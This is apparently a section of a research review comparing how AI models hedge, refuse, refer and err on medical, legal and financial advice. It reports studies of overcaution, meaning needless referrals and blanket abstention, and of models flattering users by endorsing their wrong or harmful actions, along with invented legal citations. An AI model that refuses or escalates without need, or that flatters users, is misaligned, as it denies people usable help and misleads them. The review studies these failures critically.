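Defenders of direct answers can accept a good deal of hedging if it informs the user. In a useful hedge, the model names the missing fact and explains how the answer depends on it. For the man with the sore back, it might read: "Don't take this one if your regular tablets include a blood thinner. Ask the pharmacist for an alternative." A stock disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor, please consult a professional", fits every medical question, so he learns nothing about his own case from it. Models now add far fewer of these disclaimers than they did in 2022,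 which defenders of direct answers would consider no great loss unless useful hedges disappeared with them.

Useful hedges seem to be common when a test allows them. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models the 60 cases that Ramaswamy's team had written for ChatGPT Health. When the models could answer in their own words, 60% of the replies recommended more urgent care depending on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. These counts come from keyword searches, so they are approximate.

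Scoring can count such a reply as a mistake. One case describes the symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, but gives no test results. The models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The graders, who had to ignore the conditions, often recorded this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. On the four cases where the emergency department was the only accepted answer, the models' advice was not urgent enough in 50.0% of the graders' verdicts on free-text replies, but in only 20.8% of replies when the same message demanded a single letter. The models wrote new answers for each format, so part of the gap may reflect a real change in the advice.

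A conditional answer can still be too vague to act on. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) asked ChatGPT what to do about feeling dizzy. The reply began with advice to sit down and sip water, listed more than ten warning signs that should prompt an emergency call, went through the common harmless causes, and only then asked the questions that would determine what to do. Every part was relevant, but a dizzy person would struggle to find the next step. A shorter reply would put those two or three questions first, with one line about when to call an ambulance.

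Evidence on whether disclaimers change what people do is mostly indirect. Hua and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians overrode most warnings from prescribing software or grew tired of constant alarms, which suggests readers would also learn to skip a warning that appears under every answer. But patients see far fewer warnings than hospital staff do. In interviews alongside Kopka and colleagues' trial, people complained of generic replies and wanted to know how certain the advice was. A direct test would give all users the same answer, randomly add a stock disclaimer, a useful hedge or neither, and record whether they went to a doctor.

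### What too much caution costs

Language models rarely refused to answer answerable questions, the plainest form of excess caution, in the one large test of public-service questions. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built 22,066 questions and answers from the British government's website, on subjects such as benefits, tax and immigration. They treat abstention as a safeguard against misinformation but also as a loss, because people who get no answer must find it themselves. Without worked examples in the prompt, the 11 models had abstention rates from 0% to 1.37%.

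That is close to what these questions call for, because a language model wrote each one from a page that contained the answer, so few should need an abstention. The result rules out widespread over-refusal on these questions but doesn't show what the models do when a fact is missing. It also doesn't separate useful hedges from stock disclaimers, because a reply that answers and then recommends an expert counts as an answer. Over-refusal may be more common on other kinds of question, and some training methods go so far that a model abstains on nearly everything.

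Needless referral is better documented. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, report that when ChatGPT Health overstated the urgency of a non-urgent case, it usually recommended a scheduled appointment instead of staying at home, and never sent the patient to an emergency department. An appointment is a small burden for someone with insurance and a free afternoon, but users who turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit may be unable to follow that advice.

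Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 stages of cases in which a patient gradually reveals more information. Another model classified each reply as asking for more information or as recommending self-care, routine care or urgent care. The 11 models then answered again with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action.

| Average over the 11 models | Patient's words alone | With the instruction |
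|---|---|---|
| Recommended professional care when it was not yet or not at all warranted | 41% | 49% |
| Failed to recommend professional care when it was warranted | 31% | 14% |
| Recommended urgent care when it was not warranted | 12% | 8% |
| Asked for information when that was the right step | 19% | 34% |

The instruction cut missed referrals by more than half but increased needless ones. In many of the needless referrals, the models recommended an appointment when they should have asked a question first. The test may understate how often the models asked questions, because questions tend to come at the end of a reply and a length limit may have cut short about 14% of the replies to prompts containing only the patient's words.

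Other recent tests found less excess caution. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 gave overly urgent advice in 5% to 7% of replies to questions about breathing and lung problems, and gave no clear recommendation in 1% to 4%. On the high-risk questions, their advice was not urgent enough in 8% to 22% of replies. Excess caution is a real fault, but its frequency varies greatly with the test, and the same model can overstate the urgency of a sore throat and understate that of asthma.

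### When a wrong answer is worse than none

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* challenges the strongest part of the access argument. It argues that people without lawyers often leave out important facts and are also the least able to notice a wrong answer, which they may trust more if it confirms their existing theory of the case. Better models could then widen the gap between rich and poor litigants, since a lawyer can supply clean facts and check the result. This prediction is untested, but the same reasoning applies to patients. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese symptom descriptions, concluded that its model was unsafe because it repeatedly failed to give urgent advice in response to warning signs, not because it sent everyone to hospital.

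Whether a direct answer beats no answer depends on the cost of an error and on what the user would do otherwise. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, G the gain if it is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and A the value of the user's real alternative. Answering is better when

pG − (1 − p)L > A, which means p > (A + L) / (G + L)

The dollar amounts in these two examples are invented. Suppose the tenant could recover a $1,000 deposit, and a wrong answer would cost her $200 in wasted fees. For the patient with back pain, suppose relief is worth $50 and a dangerous interaction costs $5,000.

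| User and alternative | Value of alternative | Answer is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant, no other help | $0 | 17% |
| Tenant, free advice line that succeeds 80% of the time | $800 | 83% |
| Back patient, no other help | $0 | 99.0% |
| Back patient, pharmacist at the counter | $45 | 99.9% |

The access argument works well for the tenant who has no other source of advice, because even a doubtful answer is worth having. It fails once she can call a good advice line. For the back patient, the possible harm is so large that the lack of an alternative hardly matters. Developers of medical systems already weigh errors unequally. The assistant in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* had to keep its rate of needless escalation below 30% and its rate of missed urgent cases below 5%. Its needless escalation rate was 11.0%, well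 within the limit, but its rate of missed urgent cases was 6.9%, which was too high.

### Answers that depend on the facts

The table treats p as fixed, but the assistant can raise it by asking a question. Suppose the assistant is right 50% of the time without knowing where the tenant's flat is, and 90% of the time once it knows. If she has no other help, a direct answer is worth $400 on average and an answer after the question is worth $880. Asking is better unless more than about 55% of tenants give up when they see the question. A list of deadlines for the most likely places would avoid that risk, because she could use it without replying.

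Both sides can accept this reasoning, since each wants the answer to change with the facts of the case. The triage studies also suggest that missing facts cause much of the excess caution. When Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health a description of a young man with a mild sore throat, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 runs. When the description included a negative strep test and a normal blood count, it recommended staying at home every time. Across all the non-urgent cases, adding measurements and test results reduced needless escalation from 95.3% to 34.4%.

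A system can also look for those facts methodically. In *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026), a model worked through the questions in nurses' telephone triage guidelines. Models asked directly for a verdict overstated the urgency of up to 50% of cases in the comparison subset, while the guided system did so in at most 2% and still missed few serious cases. The researchers tested their own system, and it read the facts from a nurse's intake note instead of questioning a caller.

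Advocates of direct answers and cautious designers still disagree about what to do when a user doesn't or can't answer the question. On the invented figures above, an advocate of direct answers would be right to give the tenant the most likely deadline anyway, clearly marked as a guess. A cautious designer would also be right to withhold the painkiller's name until the man says what he takes each morning, as a professional with a duty to check might do.

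## Do people prefer confident professional advice?

The preference-training and commercial explanations both assume that raters and users favour answers that sound sure, look complete and agree with them. If so, an assistant that asks a man which tablets he takes each morning before it names a painkiller may be giving good advice and still get a thumbs-down. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on people, though often with trivia or news summaries instead of professional advice.

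The experiments measure preference in different ways. In some, people rate an answer or choose between two, which is the kind of judgement that preference training uses. Others record whether people act on the answer. A tenant might rate a reply lower because it includes the words "I'm not certain about this deadline", yet check the deadline for the same reason.

### Ratings of assertive and hedged answers

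For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by language models. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that changed how the models wrote. Crowdworkers again looked for factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves, as a stand-in for experts. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

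| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors in about eleven times as many of the authoritative outputs as the crowdworkers did, but in less than twice as many of the cautious ones. These ratios are uncertain because the researchers checked at most about 60 outputs per instruction and knew what they were testing. Even so, the authoritative tone seems to have made the crowdworkers miss errors it was their job to find. A rater who knows nothing about deposit law would probably do no better at finding errors in a firmly worded letter to a landlord.

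Raters also gave higher quality scores to the outputs that other people found more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more assured, so this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher scores. Better evidence is that telling a model to be authoritative raised its quality scores slightly, while telling it to be cautious produced the lowest-rated answers.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a similar imbalance in public human preference data used to train a reward model. Expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. But expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In paired comparisons, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and also preferred plain texts to emphatic ones.

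These raters mildly disliked hedging but did not favour extra displays of confidence. If "9% less often" means a split of about 54.5 to 45.5, the gap in reward is roughly 0.18, less than half the gap in the earlier 60% example, although heavy training could still amplify it. The comparison did not control for differences in content, so some of the hedged texts may have lost because their content was worse.

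Another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggests why emphasis adds so little. They showed 25 people trivia questions about capital cities and only the opening words of a reply, then asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time, whether the opening was emphatic or plain. After a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. A plain statement already sounds confident, so an assistant can mislead the tenant about her deadline without writing "I'm certain".

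### Hedges in medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance*, tested hedges in complete medical answers. The 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search system, and half of those answers were wrong. In two of those groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge in place of "Yes" or "No". One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's unclear, but it seems". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

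| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI system |
|---|---|
| No access to the AI system | 58.4% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% |
| First-person hedges in half the answers | 74.8% |
| Impersonal hedges in half the answers | 77.6% |

Only the first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement compared with unhedged answers. Within the impersonal group, however, participants agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, also a significant difference. Kim and colleagues report that people who saw hedges, especially first-person ones, relied less on wrong answers and gave more correct answers themselves, even though the hedges were no more likely to accompany a wrong answer than a right one.

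A hedge changed far fewer decisions here than in the trivia experiment. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues' participants could read a whole answer with linked sources, while the trivia players saw only an opening phrase. If so, a single "I'm not sure" before a long, detailed recommendation may not make the man with the sore back check with a pharmacist.

The medical experiment shows that people use hedges, but not that they like them. More detailed warnings may make an assistant less appealing. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) asked people how comfortable they felt relying on a chatbot instead of an ordinary web search for health tasks. Those who had read one of four fuller explanations of the risks were generally less comfortable than those who had read a generic disclaimer. The drop was largest and most consistent for medical questions. It may usefully correct users' trust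 in chatbots, even if developers don't welcome it.

### Models against doctors and lawyers

Other experiments compare a model's advice with a professional's. This comparison is closer to the choice users face, but the two sources differ in much more than confidence.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians judged the model's answers and classed 44% as low in accuracy. This group included doubtful answers as well as plainly wrong ones, since three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to class an answer as low. In three experiments, the researchers then asked 300 lay people to judge answers from the doctors and the model.

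Participants could not tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated the model's accurate answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors', and its inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors'. They also said they would probably follow the inaccurate advice, including advice to seek medical attention they didn't need.

Greater confidence doesn't explain this result well. When one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin, the doctor said no and explained the usual treatment. The model said the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Several other sample answers show the same contrast between a blunt doctor and a vague but polite model. Length doesn't explain the result either, because the doctors' answers averaged 47 words and the model's 40 to 44. Participants did find the model's answers easier to understand,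 rating them about 4.5 out of 5 on average, against 4.3 for the doctors' answers. The doctors' samples contain typing errors and clipped phrases, so some of the model's advantage may come from tidy writing.

*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that lay people were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on lawyers' advice when they didn't know the source, and a second experiment repeated the result. In a third experiment, people asked to identify the source did better than chance but were often wrong. The researchers didn't control the length or complexity of the advice, because limits would have distorted what lawyers and models normally write. They suggest that vocabulary and sentence structure can make a model's advice sound decisive, but their design can't separate that effect from the effects of detail or clarity.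 Willingness to act also doesn't show whether the advice was right.

In a laboratory study with 64 participants, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) found that people preferred a language-model adviser with an extroverted persona to one with a different persona. They reported more satisfaction and emotional trust with the extroverted adviser, although it gave worse advice. The preference-training explanation predicts this mismatch between ratings and quality. But an extrovert can be warm and talkative without sounding certain, so the study is weak evidence that people prefer confidence. It does suggest that the saver might give a high rating to a friendly adviser who never mentions his credit card debt.

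### Agreement with the user

The evidence that users like agreement is stronger. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often than humans. This figure seems to be in percentage points, because it is close to the average of the results on the paper's three sets of prompts. On general requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39%. The models also sided with the user in 51% of disputes where the Reddit community had judged the user to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful actions.

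Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight exchanges with a model set up to be either sycophantic or critical.

| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined disputes | Real conflict |
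|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the reply | up to 15% higher | 9% higher |

In the real-conflict experiment, participants were also 13% more inclined to return to the sycophantic model for similar questions. Trust in its ability and integrity rose by 6% to 9% in the two experiments for which the paper gives percentages.

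A friendly tone can't explain these effects. One experiment varied tone separately from agreement, and tone made no significant difference to participants' judgements of the dispute or their ratings of quality. In another, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants rated it more highly than others rated the same reply when it was attributed to an AI system, but sycophancy swayed both groups' judgements about equally.

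These are medium-sized effects from single conversations in large, preregistered experiments. However, the experiments concern personal conflict, where the user wants to feel in the right. A patient who insists on the wrong diagnosis has a stronger reason to want the truth and may be more grateful for a correction. The experiments also had no neutral reply, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore measured a preference for support over criticism, which doesn't show that someone would prefer a flattering adviser to one who asked a few questions before taking a side.

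### Confidence or completeness?

In the experiments, people give lower ratings to hedged answers and refusals, and they like agreement, but there is little evidence that they reward confidence for its own sake. This supports a narrower assumption than the one the two explanations rely on. Much of the preference for models over professionals could come from clear and complete writing.

Kim and colleagues isolated confidence best, because they changed only the opening words of their answers, but they measured reliance rather than preference. Hosking and colleagues collected ratings, but their instruction to be cautious also made answers shorter, with fewer factual claims. Crowdworkers reported similar numbers of factual errors in simple and complex outputs, so an authoritative tone seems to hide errors in a way that difficult words do not. Length also affected quality scores, with raters preferring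 longer outputs until the text became repetitive.

A more complete answer can also persuade people when it is wrong. In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations made people rely more on answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers. For the tenant, a cited rule that she can look up might therefore be safer than three paragraphs explaining why the deadline applies.

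This distinction matters for the proposed fixes. If raters just liked confidence, they would prefer an unqualified answer about the deadline to any honest one. If they mainly dislike answers that leave them without help, they could rate a list of deadlines for the most likely places well, because it is complete and honest. None of these experiments compared a direct answer with a clarifying question, so they don't show how the tenant would rate being asked where the flat is.

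### Lay and expert raters

One remedy is to have experts rate the answers. A pharmacist would notice that the assistant never asked about other medicines, which most lay raters would miss. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers in Hosking and colleagues' table suggests that careful checking catches many more mistakes, though those researchers also designed the study.

Presentation influences even experts. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians rated the model's answers significantly higher when they didn't know the source than when they did. The answers were the same, so at least one set of ratings reflected something other than the advice.

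Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, recruited 210 people who give advice in their work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors. The researchers call them experts but concede that the word may not strictly apply. In the first of two studies, the raters compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with popular replies on a Reddit forum about self-discipline, without being told who had written them. They preferred the models' advice and rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on most qualities, even though GPT-5 seemed slightly less eager to please.

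In the second study, replies revised with an expert's guidance were less sycophantic, but raters didn't consistently prefer them. A developer who replaced lay raters with experienced advisers might therefore get only a weak signal against flattery, at least on everyday problems where no answer is plainly wrong. The signal should be stronger on questions about drug doses or filing deadlines, where experts can identify wrong answers.

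Besides choosing different raters, it may help to change what raters do. Hosking and colleagues found that people's overall scores tracked specific errors more closely when they checked the answer for those errors before scoring it. For example, a rater who first had to answer "Does this depend on where the tenant lives?" might be less impressed by an answer that gives one deadline for all tenants.

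### Judgements after the outcome

People gave nearly all of these ratings before anyone could know how the advice would turn out. Cheng and colleagues asked about quality and trust straight after the conversation, so the answers can't reflect whether a friendship later recovered. Kumar and colleagues did ask raters which advice would help most in the long run, and the models' lead over the Reddit replies grew, but the raters were predicting outcomes they hadn't seen.

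Zhou and colleagues also had people play 50 rounds of the capital-city game with feedback after each decision. This time the players saw full answers, half of which were wrong. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Each version of the assistant had 25 new players.

Players whose assistant hedged only when it was wrong soon learned to tell its good answers from its bad ones. After 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of its confident answers and about 1% of its hedged ones. A second assistant gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds and then behaved like the first. Its players made the right decision in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones. A third assistant hedged on five right answers early on. Its players made the right decision in 66% of the early rounds but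 98% of the later ones.

People can learn to value honest uncertainty when they see the consequences, and early overconfidence seems to do more lasting damage than early caution. The groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, which probably made the learning look easier than it is. People also get much poorer feedback on professional advice. The tenant gets one result after several weeks, and the man with the sore back may never connect a later stomach bleed with the painkiller.

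The game measured how much players relied on the assistant, so it doesn't show whether they would have rated the honest assistant higher. Researchers could test this directly by asking tenants to rate the advice on the day they receive it and again after the landlord has replied. If tenants rate a deadline stated without caveats above one stated with them at first, but below it after the reply, the problem is largely that developers ask for ratings too soon.

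## Do medicine, law and finance fail for the same reasons?

Developers train one general assistant, and people ask it medical, legal and financial questions. If its training and testing cause the failures, the model should fail in similar ways in all three fields, and a correction learned in one should carry over to the others. If the causes are particular to each field, the failures should vary with each field's sources, data and users. A free database of every court judgment would then reduce invented legal cases but would not improve advice about back pain.

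Error rates alone can't show whether medicine, law and finance fail for the same reasons. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will guess most in the field where its knowledge is weakest, so the same habit can produce a different error rate in each field. A better test is to change one factor, such as the training or the available sources, and see which fields' error rates change.

### What carries over between fields

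*AdversaRiskQA* (2026) comes close to a matched comparison because it gave the same models misleading questions about health, finance and law. On average, the models were most accurate in finance. Their scores on basic and advanced questions differed by 20.0 points in finance, 14.8 in health and 8.7 in law. In law, they scored higher on the advanced questions. These gaps seem to reflect uneven knowledge of the three fields, but "advanced" may not mean the same thing in each, and the test measured accuracy rather than how often the models declined to answer.

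*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) offers some evidence on whether a model that recognises one kind of unanswerable question also recognises others. The study tested six models for an internal signal that marks a question as unanswerable. Each signal's score is the probability that it ranks an unanswerable question above an answerable one, so 0.5 is guessing. A signal learned on one set of mathematics problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another set, and signals transferred almost as well between two sets of questions about a supplied text. Transfer between mathematics and text depended on the model and on which part of the network the researchers examined, and four of the six models failed it under a criterion set in advance.

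The reason a question has no answer may therefore matter more than its subject. A model that learned to notice a missing prescription might also notice a missing address, but not that its sources lacked a court judgment. This is a guess, because the result comes from mathematics problems and reading tests.

Caution learned in one setting also carries over to others to some extent. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a small model to abstain and say what was missing. It then abstained more often in most subjects tested, including medicine, where it had seldom done so before. The largest gains were in mathematics, which was closest to its training. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested such models outside the setting they were trained for. One model's correct abstentions rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions that had answers. A general reluctance to answer may therefore carry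 over more easily than good judgement about when to answer.

Specialist knowledge seems to be what transfers least between fields. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), extra training on financial regulations improved every model's answers about those regulations but mostly did not help with Australian legal questions.

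### Medicine: missing clues and lost information

Machcha and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to remove the most informative clue from each of about 2,000 medical exam questions, and they call the altered questions MedAbstain. They had models answer the original and altered versions with and without an option to abstain. They measured a model's uncertainty by how many answer options they had to keep to include the right one at least 90% of the time. For most models, adding the option to abstain increased uncertainty more than removing the clue did, so these models reacted more to the question's format than to the missing information. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

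Reviewers also checked 49 altered questions given to Qwen models and judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of them. The models abstained on only 5 of those. The sample is small, and the prompt gave the models little reason to abstain, since it told them that one option was correct and asked for their best effort. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found a similar weakness on clinical questions whose right answer was missing. Even the best models chose "insufficient information" in fewer than 40% of cases.

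Recent models do better in open conversation. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) withheld half of the user's last message and counted confident, definitive replies. The rate was 6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 14% for GPT-5.5, 16% for Grok 4.3 and 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each rate is based on only 50 prompts and one judging model, and the rates changed with the judge. Still, the results suggest that multiple-choice tests exaggerate how often current models ignore missing information.

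None of these tests involved a person seeking help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read everyday medical scenarios, then said which service they needed and which conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and trusted health sites.

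When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was better than the model users at naming conditions and about as good at choosing care.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models. The success rate therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points before the model made a useful suggestion, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the person's final answer. Part of the second drop reflects the scoring, because the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average and people listed only 1.33. A clarifying question can help only with the first drop, because the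 user must still recognise the right suggestion among the wrong ones.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out necessary information, and only 7 of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

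Exam scores predicted these results poorly. A model could score above 80% on licensing-exam questions about an illness while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results predicted the participants' results weakly or not at all. The trial took place in 2024 with models that are now old, and its participants were acting out an illness.

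### Law: missing and invented authorities

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models notice when the right legal authority is missing. He added a sixth option, "none of these", to 5,314 five-option questions about the rulings in American cases. In 1,670 of them, he also replaced the right statement of the ruling with a similar one from another case. He tested six ordinary language models and four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows some of the results.

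| Model | Picked a statement when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |

Demir thinks the difference comes from training. Ordinary models learn from tasks that reward answering, whereas TypeSafe trains its model Jev against outcomes instead of human preferences. The results fit this explanation only loosely, since pplx-decider picked wrong statements more often than Gemini did. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026), which tested Jev and similar models, also found that most of them had trouble detecting when the right answer was missing. So the weakness appears in medicine as well as law, and a decision model does not reliably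 avoid it.

When a model writes a free-form answer and has no authority to support it, it can invent one or misapply a real one. Demir cites two earlier studies of this problem. Dahl and colleagues reported in 2024 that general models hallucinated at least 58% of the time on legal questions. Magesh and colleagues reported in 2025 that commercial research tools, which search legal databases before answering, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Access to sources seems to help, but many errors remain. Of the 2,203 court matters in Charlotin's database, 933 involve a real authority cited for something it does not support, an error that checking whether the case exists would not catch.

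Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether newer models still produce false citations. They gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's default model and checked more than 8,000 citations against two legal databases. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These are minimum figures, because the researchers counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference.

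Obscurity does not explain well why the number of invented cases changed between models. GPT-4o models cited much less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, yet invented far fewer. Court records also did not become harder to find between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, so something about the models or how they write must have changed. Newer models may include more citations in each document and therefore cite cases they recall less reliably.

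*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) shows that reported error rates also depend on how complete the source used to check citations is, since a real case missing from it will look invented. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by using Westlaw, a large subscription service, as well as a free database. They also found that restricted access to legal records limits even the best automated citation checkers. A tenant without a subscription has the same problem when she tries to check the case in her letter.

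### Finance: missing premises and one dominant fact

*RealFin* removed a necessary premise from English investment questions and from Chinese questions on accounting, tax and related subjects, then tested 15 models on them. In the strictest version, "none of the above" replaced the option previously marked as correct. Five general-purpose models chose it an average of 66% of the time in English and 40% in Chinese. For GPT-5.1-mini, the rates were 68% and 31%. A general habit of answering doesn't explain why the same model would guess so much more on the Chinese set. Language may not be the reason either, because the two sets also cover different subjects.

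A model can also choose the right option without understanding what is missing from the question. GPT-OSS-120B picked "none of the above" on 89.1% of the English questions but correctly explained what was missing on only 20.7%. Format or marking may also have affected some of the scores, since the same model got only 10.53% on the complete Chinese questions but 84.57% on the incomplete ones.

The saver might not get good advice even if he mentions his credit card debt. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models the full profiles of 1,000 invented clients and asked for a portfolio from 20 products. They then fitted simple statistical models to find which client facts predicted the recommendations. Across most of the models, self-reported risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Aggressive clients got shares and cautious clients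 got bonds, and income made little difference.

The study measured how much the advice depended on a single fact about the client by squaring each fact's share of the weight and adding the squares. The result is 1 if one fact decides everything and 0.1 if ten facts matter equally. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for its allocation to shares. The GPT-5.4 models generally relied less on one fact, and web search reduced the dependence for some kinds of investment but not others. The study shows that the advice ignores much of the client's situation, but not how much the client loses as a result, because there is no single correct portfolio to compare it with.

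Financial advice that depends heavily on one answer is risky if people don't answer the question consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used an American survey that asked households the same risk question in 2007 and 2009. Among households where the same person answered both times, 41% gave a different answer. The researchers then gave seven recent models 800 real household profiles, changing only that answer. This moved the recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model, while repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points.

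Some movement is reasonable, because the answer does carry information. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much of a change to believe with

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

where ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts in the profile predict. With ρ = 0.47 and R² = 0.21, λ is 0.33, so an adviser should treat a one-level change in the answer as about a third of a level in the client's real attitude. On their assumptions, this would make the swings 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller. The formula treats the rest of the change as noise, although the 2008 financial crisis must have changed some people's minds. A laboratory retest over six months without a crisis produced similar swings.

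Asking the client to confirm an answer worked much better than warning the models that it was unreliable. In a scripted test, one clarifying question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client then corrected the answer. The warning alone moved the advice for cautious clients towards the middle, so the models advised people unwilling to take any risk to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%.

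### Comparing the explanations

The studies differ in what they measure, so the results below cannot rank the three fields.

| Study | Failure | Measure | Models | Result | Explanation its authors offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: Machcha and colleagues | Answering without a key fact | Abstentions where reviewers wanted one | Qwen family | 5 of 38 | No cause tested; they note that medical tests focus on accuracy |
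| Medicine: Bean and colleagues | Model knowledge not reaching users | Relevant condition named | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | 94.9% alone, under 34.5% with users | Information lost in both directions |
| Law: Demir | Choosing an authority when none fits | Wrong picks when the right one is absent | Six language models, four decision models | 38–86% and 30–61% | Training and grading reward answers |
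| Law: Liu and colleagues | Inventing or misnaming cases | Share of citations | Eight ChatGPT generations | 1.23% at best, 6.57% for GPT-5.1 | No cause given for the rise; closed databases hinder checking |
| Finance: Ross and Lo | Neglecting most client facts | Weight on risk tolerance | GPT-4o, three GPT-5.4 models | 57–88% across most models | Shortcut learning, meaning reliance on an obvious feature |
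| Finance: Bakshi and colleagues | Overreacting to one unreliable answer | Change in stock share | Seven models from five providers | 24–35 points | Models treat a noisy answer as precise |
| Finance: *RealFin* | Answering without a premise | "None of the above" chosen | Five general models | 66% in English, 40% in Chinese | Training rewards producing a response |

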